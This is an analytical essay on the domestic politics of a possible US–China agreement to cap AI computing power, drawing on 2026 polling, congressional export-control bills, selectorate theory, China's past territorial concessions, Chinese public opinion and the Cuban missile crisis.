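- In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI rules that might cede the American lead to China. Most still wanted the rules, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.
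- In September 2026, 63 percent of respondents to a Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk, they split, as Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, notes.

Some of the polls most favorable to AI regulation come from groups that want it. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists worried about their jobs, paid for a survey in which AI guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology (first reported by Jones (2026) in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). *The AI Safety Majority*, from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, suggests how much wording matters. When the group asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight different ways, support ranged from 59 to 78 percent.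 A 19-point swing would not reverse majorities as large as Quinnipiac's, but it could easily reverse a close result like Politico's.

Party differences are larger on China than on safety. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) covers 3,488 adults surveyed in late June. *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September poll of 1,007 likely voters, asked whether they prioritised safety or innovation in AI.

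| | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of China, 0–100 | 45 | 31 | Kafura |
| American leadership in AI is extremely or very important | 34% | 54% | Pew Research Center |
| Ban all AI chip sales to China | 50% | 67% | American Compass |
| AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | Ortutay and Sanders |
| Safety comes before innovation | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |

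Pew also asked which country was more advanced in developing AI. Twelve percent said the United States, 36 percent said China, and a third were unsure. Specialists count a cap on computing power as an American concession because they think American models are ahead, but a voter who thinks China is winning could see it as a way to hold China back. Opponents of a treaty would try to correct that impression, but they would have to persuade people that America was ahead, which would make warnings about losing the race sound less urgent.

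Most of these questions are about rules that the United States would adopt alone. An agreement would also bind China, which should add to its appeal. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, most voters wanted both stricter rules at home and slower AI development in China, and a common cap would offer both. But the cap would only work if China complied, and people who dislike the Chinese government may doubt that it would. A survey experiment could separate these effects by describing the same cap to everyone and varying whether China had also signed and whether inspectors could verify compliance. Until someone runs one, the safest reading of the polls is that voters probably would not punish a president for limiting AI, but might well punish one for trusting China or selling it chips.

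### The midterm elections

Before the November 2026 elections, 71 percent of respondents in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) said they preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. In a separate study, more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and Mousicos (2026) suggested in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that the issue might affect the result. Democrats then won control of Congress, and later that month The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked Americans why they thought the party had won.

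AI probably contributed little to the victory. Voters can prefer a candidate's position on AI and still decide on other grounds, and about four in ten respondents in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled various policies better than he had. On AI regulation, 24 percent answered "about the same", more than for any other policy. In major races where AI became prominent, the debate was often about data centres. Trump himself seems to have mattered far more. In July, 42 percent of voters told Pew Research Center (2026) that they thought of their vote as against him, and 22 percent as for him.

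The defeat is also poor evidence that voters punish leaders for being friendly to China. Trump was unpopular for many other reasons, including a war and inflation. If he had feared this punishment, he could have put off Xi's visit until after the election, but he gave Xi a state dinner at the White House on 24 September, less than six weeks before the vote.

### What Congress can do

Even if a president avoids a Senate vote by signing an executive agreement, Congress can change export law, refuse funding, summon witnesses and delay appointments.

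The most direct of these powers is writing export law. The president's officials decide which chips may go to China, but Congress can pass stricter rules, and two-thirds of both houses can override a veto. Congress can also block cooperation through its control of spending. Since 2011 it has forbidden NASA to spend money on bilateral projects with China without special permission. A similar clause could stop the officials who test AI models from sharing their methods with Chinese colleagues.

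A single senator can slow a nomination by placing a hold on it, which means refusing the unanimous consent that the Senate uses to save time. By custom, the senior members of the foreign affairs committees can also hold up arms sales. Lawmakers have no similar power over chip sales, but some want to create one. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee overwhelmingly approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China much as it can with weapons.

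Other chip bills have had mixed success. The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. It would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China, but negotiators for the two houses dropped it from the final text in December. Senators from both parties then introduced the SAFE Chips Act, and the House later advanced its large batch of export control bills. In September 2026 Congress was still considering several bills to limit sales of high-end chips and close smuggling loopholes, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank (Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under Democratic majorities.

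Congress has complained about chip sales for a year but has found them difficult to stop. Hearings are easier to arrange, and on 3 December 2026 senators questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. PBS News, in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), reports that he now believes smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Such testimony gives opponents of chip sales new evidence, even when they lack the votes for a law.

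A smaller group in Congress wants to restrain American AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", and Trump recommended in September that Xi do the same, so the sponsors and the administration use almost the same term for different things. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three milder proposals that would create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican backer. None of the four proposals has become law.

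These proposals would bind American companies whatever China did. Their supporters should therefore find it easier to accept a cap that bound both countries, and China hawks could accept one too if they trusted the inspections and the United States kept its export controls on chips. The two groups would form the kind of coalition Putnam described, in which people support different parts of the same agreement. But China wants looser export controls in return for accepting limits, and that concession could lose the hawks' support.

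Congressional inaction also makes it easier for a president to agree to sell chips and harder to agree to limit computing power. Opponents of chip sales have to pass a law to stop them, probably over a veto. But a president would probably need a new law to cap the computing power of private American companies, so opponents of a cap could win if Congress did nothing. A president is therefore freer to sell chips, which voters dislike, than to accept limits on computing power, which many of them want.

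### Nvidia and the AI developers

American companies disagree about what a good China policy would be. Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act and wants to sell chips in China, so it has strong reason to support warmer relations. But a cap on the computing power that companies may use for training would reduce demand for its chips in both countries, so Nvidia would have good reason to oppose one.

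Companies that develop AI models compete with Chinese developers and gain if those rivals cannot buy the best chips. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has long argued for strict export controls. AI companies would also lose some freedom under a cap. But by the autumn of 2026, Ortutay and Sanders report, leaders of some of them were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. A company that wants to slow down has less to fear if its foreign competitors must slow down too.

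A president could therefore find corporate allies for either kind of deal, but they would be different companies. Their support could even do harm, since three-quarters of Americans told a Quinnipiac University poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Chip sales are easy for opponents to attack because they obviously benefit a company. When Trump backed Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, despite concerns about Chinese espionage, Democrats accused him of putting company profits before national security.

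### The president's own side

Elizabeth Saunders, one of the three political scientists who studied the ratification premium, argues that presidents seldom worry most about voters. Her book *The Insiders' Game* (2024), about how American presidents choose between war and peace, focuses on legislators, military leaders and senior officials. These insiders can refuse to cooperate, or criticise the president publicly and alert voters who had not been paying attention. Presidents win them over by making concessions on other policies, offering jobs and budgets, and controlling who gets information. Saunders thinks this bargaining is harder for dovish presidents, who may fight wars they would rather avoid to keep hawkish insiders on their side.

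Her evidence comes from wars, so it may not apply to AI agreements, but it suggests a way to tell the two kinds of constraint apart. If voters were the main obstacle to conciliation, a president would meet little resistance when most of the public wanted cooperation. Trump met plenty of resistance in 2026, even though most of the public wanted cooperation.

Some of the resistance to better relations with China came from Trump's own administration. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, China hawks in the government tried to weaken the case for better relations before the Beijing summit in May. The State Department imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, and the Treasury punished refineries that bought Iranian oil. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese organisations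 of stealing American AI on an "industrial scale". Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges against a Californian mayor for acting as an illegal Chinese agent. Axios treats all of this as an effort to spoil the summit, but some of it may have been ordinary law enforcement that came at an awkward time. Kratsios also made his accusation in a White House memo, which seems an unlikely way to defy the president.

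In Beijing, Trump welcomed Chinese students and defended purchases of American farmland by buyers linked to China, going beyond what his party was used to hearing. He had already suggested letting Chinese carmakers into the United States. David Meale, a former American diplomat in Beijing, says in *Can Trump sustain his detente with China?* (Seth, 2026) that turning this warmth into policy would "run up against a deeply institutionalised Washington consensus on China risk". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, had advised Trump before the trip not to sell China the best American technology. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, called for no concessions, and other allies were privately alarmed.

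The complaints grew after Xi's visit to Washington in September. Many Republicans had expected Trump to put pressure on Xi, but ABC News' *Trump-Xi takeaways* (2026) reported a lavish welcome and few tangible results. Republicans openly questioned the strategy, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 'inexplicable' charm offensive toward his own enemies leaves GOP reeling* (2026), which summarised reporting by The Hill. The charge of weakness also came from the left. In *Trump’s Pander Diplomacy*, a column for the progressive American Prospect, Kuttner (2026) called the summit a clear win for America's main adversary.

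By late November, after Trump had met Xi again and supported Huang, former officials and other experts were saying Republicans might feel bold enough to challenge his China policy more strongly. Political Wire's *Trump’s Embrace of Xi and Huang Stuns China Critics* (2026) quotes The New York Times, which called Trump's actions "a shocking rebuff" to the lawmakers, officials and strategists of both parties who want a Cold War approach to Beijing. Because the election was over, their objections could not have lost him votes that year, but they could still reduce his support in Congress.

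### Trump, and a president without his reputation

Trump has spent years attacking China and has a strong hold on the Republican Party, so if the hawk's advantage exists anywhere, it should help him. He has taken several steps that hawks dislike. Harding notes that a White House review was still holding up an arms package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion, and that in July the administration had lifted some of its sanctions over Hong Kong. Trump also hosted Xi and allowed chip sales. Insiders objected each time, but he mostly got his way.

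Republican voters would probably let Trump go further on AI. In May 2026, ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) asked 750 of them about a plan, described as one Trump was considering, for the government to test advanced AI before release, and 77 percent supported it. Naming Trump in the question may have raised support, but a trusted president would have the same advantage in a real debate. Many Republicans also have no settled opinion for him to overcome. In *Trump and AI*, 40 percent of them approved of his AI policy, 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent were unsure.

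Trump's core supporters are cool towards China, which suggests that this trust has limits, and a deal that included chips would test it. But Trump did not try to persuade them to accept an agreement to slow AI down. He argued that slowing down would help China. His own view seems to have limited him more than his voters would have, which counts against premise 4.

A future dovish president, most likely a Democrat, would start with voters more open to an agreement. In the Chicago Council's survey, 72 percent of liberal Democrats and 64 percent of moderate and conservative Democrats preferred cooperation with China, and Democrats worry more than Republicans about the speed of AI. These voters would have little reason to punish the president for agreeing to a cap. Such a president would have more trouble with Congress and the security agencies. Democrats are unlikely to hold two-thirds of the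 Senate, so a treaty would need Republican votes, and Republicans would have no loyalty to the president to offset their distrust of China.

The new president's own party could also be a problem. Democrats spent the autumn of 2026 attacking Trump as soft on China, and anyone who joined in would have to explain why a Democrat's compromise was different. A history of toughness on chips might help a little, because it makes a politician look less like a dove. But voters would still have to rely on intelligence officials, generals and senators with access to secret reports to tell them whether China was keeping to the cap. If those people said China was cheating, or only that they could not be sure, a popular agreement could quickly become unpopular.

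## What one-party rule lets a leader do

An American president who signs an AI agreement with China has to worry about voters and insiders. According to premise 3, Xi Jinping has little to fear from either. The evidence for this is stronger about voters than about insiders, and stronger about Xi than about one-party leaders in general.

### Why a small coalition is cheap to keep loyal

Selectorate theory, developed by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, assumes that leaders want to stay in office. It distinguishes the winning coalition from the selectorate, which is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as money, posts and contracts, or with public goods that everyone enjoys, such as security and roads.

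Suppose a government has revenue *R*, a selectorate of *S* people and a winning coalition of *W* people. A supporter who is thinking of joining a challenger can reason as follows:

1. If the challenger wins, each member of the new coalition can receive at most R/W.
2. The supporter might not get a place in that coalition. The chance of getting one is W/S.
3. Joining the challenger is therefore worth (R/W) × (W/S), or R/S, on average.

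The leader can keep each supporter by paying slightly more than R/S. This costs about R × W/S in total, and the leader can spend the rest freely. The table compares two hypothetical leaders who each have revenue of 1,000 and a selectorate of 100. Each then signs a foreign agreement that supporters dislike and that a challenger promises to cancel.

| | Coalition of 10 | Coalition of 60 |
|---|---|---|
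| Cost of keeping supporters loyal | 100 | 600 |
| Left for the leader | 900 | 400 |
| Compensation if each supporter dislikes the deal as much as losing 5 | 50 | 300 |
| Compensation if each dislikes it as much as losing 8 | 80 | 480 |

The leader with the small coalition can easily afford either deal. The other leader could afford only the milder one, and it would use up most of the spare money.

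In the theory, as a leader's coalition grows, public goods become a cheaper way than cash to satisfy supporters. Democratic leaders, who need large coalitions, therefore survive by choosing policies that work. Leaders with small coalitions can survive bad policies as long as they can pay insiders.

The theory therefore predicts that autocrats will find it easier to make concessions their people dislike, especially if those concessions earn something the autocrats can share out. Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith found this pattern in foreign aid from rich countries between 1960 and 2001, where recipients with small coalitions were more likely to adopt the policies donors wanted. Egypt's peace with Israel is a standard example, because it was unpopular among Egyptians but valuable to foreign donors.

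An AI agreement fits this pattern only if it brings Beijing something to distribute. American chips would do so, because Xi could direct them to favoured companies and laboratories. A cap on computing power with nothing in return would leave some insiders worse off, including generals who want military AI and officials who have built careers on developing AI. Xi would have to compensate them with money he already had, or count on them being too weak to object.

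### When insiders can punish a leader

Jessica Weeks, a political scientist, disputes the theory's picture of insiders. Many of them owe their power to seniority or competence and would keep it under a new leader. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks (2012) argues that institutions in some dictatorships allow insiders to hold leaders accountable for foreign policy.

The main difficulty for insiders who want to remove a leader is acting together. An insider who moves against the leader alone may go to prison, so each will join only if enough others are likely to. Leaders who control the secret police can discover who is plotting. If they also control appointments, they can fill high offices with people who would lose their posts if the leader were removed. Nikita Khrushchev had too little control over either. The Soviet officials who removed him in 1964 got the KGB, the secret police, to cooperate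 before they acted, and nearly all the top officials kept their posts afterwards.

Weeks sorts autocracies into four types. *Checks and Balances*, a teaching chapter that uses her data, explains that they differ in whether civilians or soldiers rule and in whether an elite audience constrains the leader.

| Type | Who rules | Do insiders constrain the leader? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilians | Yes | Soviet Union after Stalin |
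| Junta | Soldiers | Yes | Argentina, 1976–83 |
| Boss | A civilian | No | Soviet Union under Stalin |
| Strongman | A soldier | No | Chile under Pinochet |

Weeks first tested a version of this idea on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. By Fearon's logic, other countries should resist a leader's threats less often if insiders can punish that leader for backing down. She estimated that the target of a threat had about a 27 percent chance of resisting when the threat came from a democracy or a single-party state, and about a 48 percent chance when it came from a regime built around one person. Fearon had expected democracies to have an advantage, but most of it disappeared once Weeks distinguished between types of autocracy.

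The size of the winning coalition also stopped predicting resistance once Weeks accounted for regime type. This suggests that control of the police and of appointments matters more than the number of people a leader has to satisfy. The test is indirect, because it measures how foreigners respond to threats rather than what insiders do to leaders. Countries might resist personal dictators for other reasons, such as the weak armies these dictators keep for fear of a coup. Weeks checked for this and found little sign that it explained the result.

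Insiders who can punish a leader are not always hawks. Weeks finds that civilian elites are more sceptical of using force than the officers behind a junta. A contributor to a roundtable on her work at ISSF, a forum for research on international security, concludes that machines, her term for civilian regimes whose elites can punish the leader, can be as peaceful as democracies. A collective leadership in Beijing might punish Xi for conceding too much on AI, but it might also object if he took dangerous risks to win the race.

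### Machine or boss

A short University of Wisconsin–Madison profile of Jessica Weeks gives Mao Zedong as an example of a dictator whom nobody could check. After Mao's death, China's leaders came to face more checks. Senior figures bargained over appointments, and the constitution limited the president to two terms.

Xi has reversed much of this. His anti-corruption campaign removed powerful rivals. In 2018 China's legislature abolished the presidential term limit, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader with allies filling the top committee. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of the country's most senior generals. Researchers identify personal rule partly by asking whether the leader personally controls the security services and whether high office depends on the leader's favour. On both questions, China under Xi now looks closer to a "boss" regime than a "machine".

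Weeks's *Dictators at War and Peace* supports premise 3. It argues that some autocrats are punished at home for foreign policy failures, while others can survive anything short of a severe military defeat. A disappointing AI agreement would be far less damaging than that.

The classification is still uncertain. The party has kept its Politburo and Central Committee, so insiders already have a way to act together. Repeated purges suggest that a leader can remove anyone, but they may also mean that the leader keeps finding people to fear. Weeks argues that outsiders can usually tell whether insiders in a stable regime could punish the leader. Western newspapers, for example, were reporting on Khrushchev's insecurity well before he fell. Outsiders have a harder time learning which deals the insiders would reject.

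### Where China has conceded

China has often made large concessions to its neighbours. Fravel (2005), in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation*, counted 23 territorial disputes since 1949 and found that China had offered substantial compromises in 17, 15 of which ended in a final settlement. It usually received less than half the land in dispute.

| Territory | Disputes | Disputes in which China offered a compromise |
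|---|---|---|
| Frontier regions along the land border | 16 | 16 |
| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 |
| Homeland areas (Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao) | 3 | 0 |

Fravel attributes China's territorial compromises to regime insecurity, meaning threats to the leadership from inside the country. In most disputes, the safest course for a government is to delay. Fighting is risky and giving up land is unpopular, but it can repeat its claim for decades with little risk. Unrest at home gives it a reason to compromise, because neighbours can shelter rebels or help to stop them. China's compromises came in clusters, after the revolt in Tibet, the failure of the Great Leap Forward (Mao's disastrous economic campaign), the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and separatist violence in the Xinjiang region in the 1990s.

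China gave up most of the land it claimed in Central Asia, and in return its neighbours promised to act against separatists. It took about 22 percent of the disputed land on its border with Kazakhstan and 32 percent on its border with Kyrgyzstan. It also dropped most of its claim to 28,000 square kilometres of the Pamir mountains in Tajikistan, a claim Chinese governments had pressed since the nineteenth century. Kazakhstan sent suspects back to China, closed newspapers and dissolved political parties.

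Chinese insiders sometimes objected to these bargains. An interviewee in Beijing told Fravel that the army had withdrawn its members from a joint group on the Vietnamese border to protest the concessions. Resistance on both sides helped delay the final treaty until 1999, six years after the two governments had agreed on its principles. But the army did not stop the treaty, which gave China half of the disputed land.

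The record supports the claim that Chinese leaders can concede, but in Fravel's cases they did so when they felt insecure and another country could help. This does not fit the usual reasoning behind premise 3, that autocrats concede because they are secure at home. Autocrats in general do not concede more readily than democratic leaders either. Fravel cites a study by Paul Huth and Todd Allee, who found that democracies challenging a border were more likely than autocracies to seek negotiations, and that the two were equally likely to offer concessions once talks began.

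Chinese leaders have been less flexible at sea. The only offshore compromise Fravel identifies was over an island that Beijing transferred to North Vietnam in 1957. In *Things Fall Apart* (2015), he describes how China's good relations with its neighbours had begun to unravel as it asserted its maritime claims. Even so, Tønnesson argues in *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* (2023) that over three decades China has tended to back down when it risked a major conflict, though with plenty of tough talk.

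AI has something in common with both the frontier and the homeland disputes. A government can bargain over limits on computing power, as China did over remote mountains. But the party has made AI central to its plans for national strength, so accepting a limit could look more like giving up something essential. China also made most of its border concessions to weaker countries, so critics could not easily claim that it had been coerced.

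### What the Chinese public will accept

The party can decide how much pressure the public puts on it. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist who studies nationalism in China, compares two crises with the United States. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The government allowed large protests outside American diplomatic buildings. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island, and the Chinese pilot died. This time the authorities prevented protests and released the American crew after 11 days.

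Weiss argues that protests are dangerous to the party. A patriotic crowd may turn against the government, and breaking it up makes the party look unpatriotic. Allowing protests therefore gives foreigners a reason to believe that Beijing will not back down, while stopping them early leaves it room to compromise. The bombed embassy may have angered people more than the collision over the sea, but the contrast between Beijing's responses suggests that Chinese leaders kept public anger from limiting them in 2001.

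Chinese people also judge how a leader backs down, much as Americans do. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, ran a survey experiment in China in 2015 to find out which explanations would make a concession more acceptable. Respondents considered a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan. Some learned only that the leader had made concessions, which gave the researchers a baseline, while others also read one of five explanations:

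| Explanation for backing down | Approval compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| China will use economic sanctions instead of force | Higher |
| China is a peaceful nation | Higher |
| Conflict would harm China's development | Higher |
| China has accepted mediation by the United Nations | Higher |
| The United States has made military threats | Lower |

The fall in approval after American threats was especially clear among nationalists and hawks. An American president defending an AI agreement at home would want to say that pressure had forced China to sign, which is the explanation that would hurt Xi most. Xi could describe the agreement as protecting China's development or as joining an international effort, but Chinese readers might still learn what the president had said.

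Tough talk can make it harder or easier for a Chinese leader to back down. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two survey experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes, one about an imaginary crisis and one that reminded people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction after the government had explicitly threatened force, which resembles the audience cost that Tomz measured in the United States. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government didn't act on. Approval of restraint also rose when the government promised future success or recalled past injustices by foreign powers.

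However, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* that leaders who invoke foreign provocations face more disapproval if they then fail to act toughly. This implies that Beijing could denounce American "containment" in general terms and still sign an AI deal, but would have more trouble signing one after presenting a particular chip ban as an insult that China had to avenge.

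Recent polling suggests that many Chinese people would accept a trade even over territory. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors*, surveyed 2,506 adults about Scarborough Shoal, a reef that China disputes with the Philippines. If the Philippines reduced its military cooperation with the United States and removed missiles that could reach Beijing, 43 percent would support China backing down and 39 percent would not. If the Philippines instead endorsed China's position on Taiwan, 38 percent would support backing down and 45 percent would be against it. The more popular bargain would weaken the American position in Asia, so the result is only weak evidence of how the public would view concessions to Washington itself.

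The people closest to power may be harder to satisfy than the public. The Rising Powers Initiative summarises five surveys in which Chinese attitudes were more hawkish than dovish, and in which elites and active internet users favoured military strength more than other citizens did. These elites could not necessarily threaten Xi, but a leader who ignored the public and listened only to insiders might still hear more opposition to a compromise.

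The party can't simply choose what people think, either. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese opinion and international conflict, warns against exaggerating the state's influence, because citizens weigh the costs of a dispute for themselves. This can help a leader who wants to compromise, since support for a hawkish policy sometimes fades and backing down becomes the popular choice.

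### Elections, information and institutions

Survey answers do not show how disapproval would hurt Xi. One-party rule protects him because he faces no competitive election, the state controls information, and no independent legislature or court can block him. Each of these would help him in a different way if he accepted an AI agreement that looked weak at home.

Without elections, no rival can campaign against the agreement and no party can gain seats by calling Xi weak. He also does not need a hawkish reputation to reassure voters. This frees him almost completely from public pressure, but it does not protect him from generals or party leaders.

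One-party rule also weakens companies that might oppose a deal. Nvidia could lobby openly against the GAIN AI Act because American politicians need money and votes. Chinese founders have learned to be careful. Wang describes how the authorities stopped executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while they investigated its sale to Meta, and then blocked the sale. Jack Ma, the country's best-known entrepreneur, largely vanished from public life for years after he criticised financial regulators. A Chinese company that disliked a cap on computing power could complain privately to officials, but organising a public campaign would be reckless.

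The Chinese government controls information, so it can choose what people learn about an agreement. It could publicise the American concessions, keep its own vague and delete posts that called the deal a surrender. Censors have already removed articles about whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world, and others calling for foreign AI tools to be allowed. People can still complain online about scams and lost jobs, particularly when they present these as problems for a responsible government to solve.

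Experts can also advise the leadership within limits that the party sets, so a scientist might warn that advanced AI is dangerous. But China lacks the independent unions, campaign groups and investigative journalists who could turn such a warning into political pressure. Censorship would give Xi less protection from senior officials, who would know the terms of an agreement whatever the newspapers printed.

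The lack of independent institutions matters most after a deal is signed. Even if Congress passed a cap on computing power, American companies could challenge it in court. China's legislature formally approves treaties but does not defy the party leadership. Chinese courts sometimes rule against companies, and one recently decided that an employer could not fire a worker on the grounds that AI had taken over the job, but the courts do not overrule the party on national strategy. If Xi wanted a cap, officials could order companies to obey it.

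The institutions that would have to carry out a cap on AI are currently working to expand it. A 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2025 Xi called for national resources to speed up the use of AI across the economy. Ministries, local governments, banks and research institutes have all organised their work around this policy. They could not easily defeat a cap in public, but they could exploit loopholes or carry it out slowly.

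China also has no organised movement for an agreement. Many American voters want slower AI, and a president could use their support against hawks in Congress. A Chinese leader who wanted to slow down would have to rely on scientists and officials for support, and he would face no campaign to stop him if he preferred to keep racing. One-party rule therefore makes it easier for Xi both to accept a deal and to refuse one. Wang writes that Beijing's idea of AI safety includes ideological control and regime security. If Fravel's account of the border disputes applies here, Chinese leaders would be most willing to concede when they saw AI as a threat to their rule and believed that American cooperation would reduce the threat.

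### Telling real limits from claimed ones

Censorship makes a concession easier to defend at home, but it also hides how much opposition there is. The Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* points out that Beijing often tells foreign governments that popular nationalism prevents it from compromising, even though it has extensive means of controlling opinion. A foreign negotiator cannot easily tell whether online anger is a genuine limit on Chinese leaders, something they have encouraged, or both.

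Foreigners give such claims some weight. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 international affairs experts, mostly in the Indo-Pacific, about imaginary crises between China and their own countries. He compared their views before and after Beijing issued a public threat, led a wave of online outrage and allowed demonstrations. A large majority considered Chinese public opinion significant, and the experts' estimates of the risk that China would use force rose. But the policies they preferred generally became less favourable to Beijing, so the appearance of public anger did not win it concessions.

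People's own feelings about China may also affect what they believe. Chubb (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, sees good reasons to expect this and tests it with a survey of 13,051 people in 11 countries. If feelings matter, an American hawk and an American dove could look at the same Chinese protest and disagree about whether Xi was free to compromise.

In AI talks, the American side would face more of this uncertainty. Chinese diplomats can check what an American president says about domestic opposition by reading polls, bills and speeches in Congress. If Xi said that his generals would never accept foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres, Washington would have little evidence to check his claim against. In the earlier example, Beijing's floor was 30, or 40 if a tougher audience at home had a say. An American president who mistook a real floor of 40 for a bluff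 might hold out for a deal at 35 and end up with no deal.

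## When one-party leaders lose that freedom

Censorship and control over appointments give Xi Jinping much of his freedom to sign an unpopular deal. He has less of it when the people around him, or Xi himself, stop believing that Americans will keep their word. Loss of faith in a rival can narrow what an autocrat signs by three routes:

- **Public anger.** People may see any concession as a betrayal, and a protest against a foreign country may turn on the regime.
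- **Elite attack.** Other leaders may cite the concession as proof that the leader is naive or reckless.
- **The leader's own doubt.** The leader may expect the rival to cheat and so refuse a deal that nobody at home would have opposed.

Public anger and elite attacks constrain a leader only if there is an audience at home, but doubt about an agreement would stop even a dictator who had nobody at home to fear.

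### What a deal is worth if the other side may cheat

Suppose that an agreement to cap computing power would cost Beijing 20, mainly in slower AI development. It would bring Beijing 50 if Washington complied, and nothing if Washington cheated. If Beijing thinks the probability of American compliance is *p*, the deal is worth on average:

50p − 20

At a 70 percent chance of compliance, the deal is worth +15 and Beijing should sign. At 30 percent, the same text is worth −5 and Beijing should refuse. The break-even point is 40 percent, the cost divided by the benefit.

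The same calculation applies to Washington, and doubt in either government is enough to prevent a deal. The American break-even point may also be higher, because the country in the lead gives up more under a common cap. If Washington gave up 30 and gained 50 in return, American leaders would need to be at least 60 percent sure of China.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes a similar point, that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes as a substitute for trust. In the example, brakes would help by reducing what Beijing loses if Washington cheats:

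| If Washington cheats | Value at 70% | Value at 30% | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing loses the full 20 | +15 | −5 | 40% |
| Beijing finds out early and loses only 10 | +18 | +2 | 25% |
| Beijing also falls further behind and loses 30 | +12 | −12 | 50% |

Without inspections, an AI agreement could easily resemble the bottom row, since a country that secretly exceeded the cap would pull ahead of one that kept to it. Inspections would move the agreement towards the middle row, but they also require some trust. *MAD problem* (2026), an article from The Economist, reports that some people in China suspect that requests to share safety data are a ruse to obtain Chinese technology.

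The calculation also assumes that having no agreement is worth zero. If it were worth −15, because a crisis was getting out of control, Beijing should sign even at 30 percent, since −5 is the smaller loss. Nikita Khrushchev was in roughly this position in October 1962.

### The Cuban missile crisis

That month the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy demanded their removal and ordered the navy to stop further deliveries. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, told Moscow on 25 October that Kennedy had staked his reputation on the outcome and might gamble on an invasion (Dobrynin (1962), in *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A. Dobrynin*).

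Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in exchange. Kennedy was willing to do this if it stayed secret. On the evening of 27 October he sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy offered a promise not to invade Cuba and the removal of the Jupiters in "four or five months", according to the Wilson Center. The next morning Khrushchev announced on the radio that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

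Khrushchev then tried to get the Turkish half of the bargain in writing. He sent President Kennedy a private letter that confirmed it and acknowledged how delicate the subject was for the president. Robert Kennedy returned the letter to Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's report, held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Robert Kennedy explained that such a document might surface one day and do "irreparable harm to my political career".

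The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes how President Kennedy protected the secret. He misled all three of his living predecessors about how the crisis had ended. He also helped a friend, Charles Bartlett, with a magazine article in which the Soviet leader simply "blinked". The article accused Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, of appeasement, saying he had wanted "a Munich" because he had suggested trading missiles. Kennedy had written that line into the draft himself, although he had just made the same trade.

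His advisers kept the secret for more than 25 years. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's diary of the crisis for publication, cut the references to the trade. He admitted this at a conference in Moscow in January 1989. According to the National Security Archive, American participants at that conference were the first to confirm authoritatively that the Jupiters had been part of a deal.

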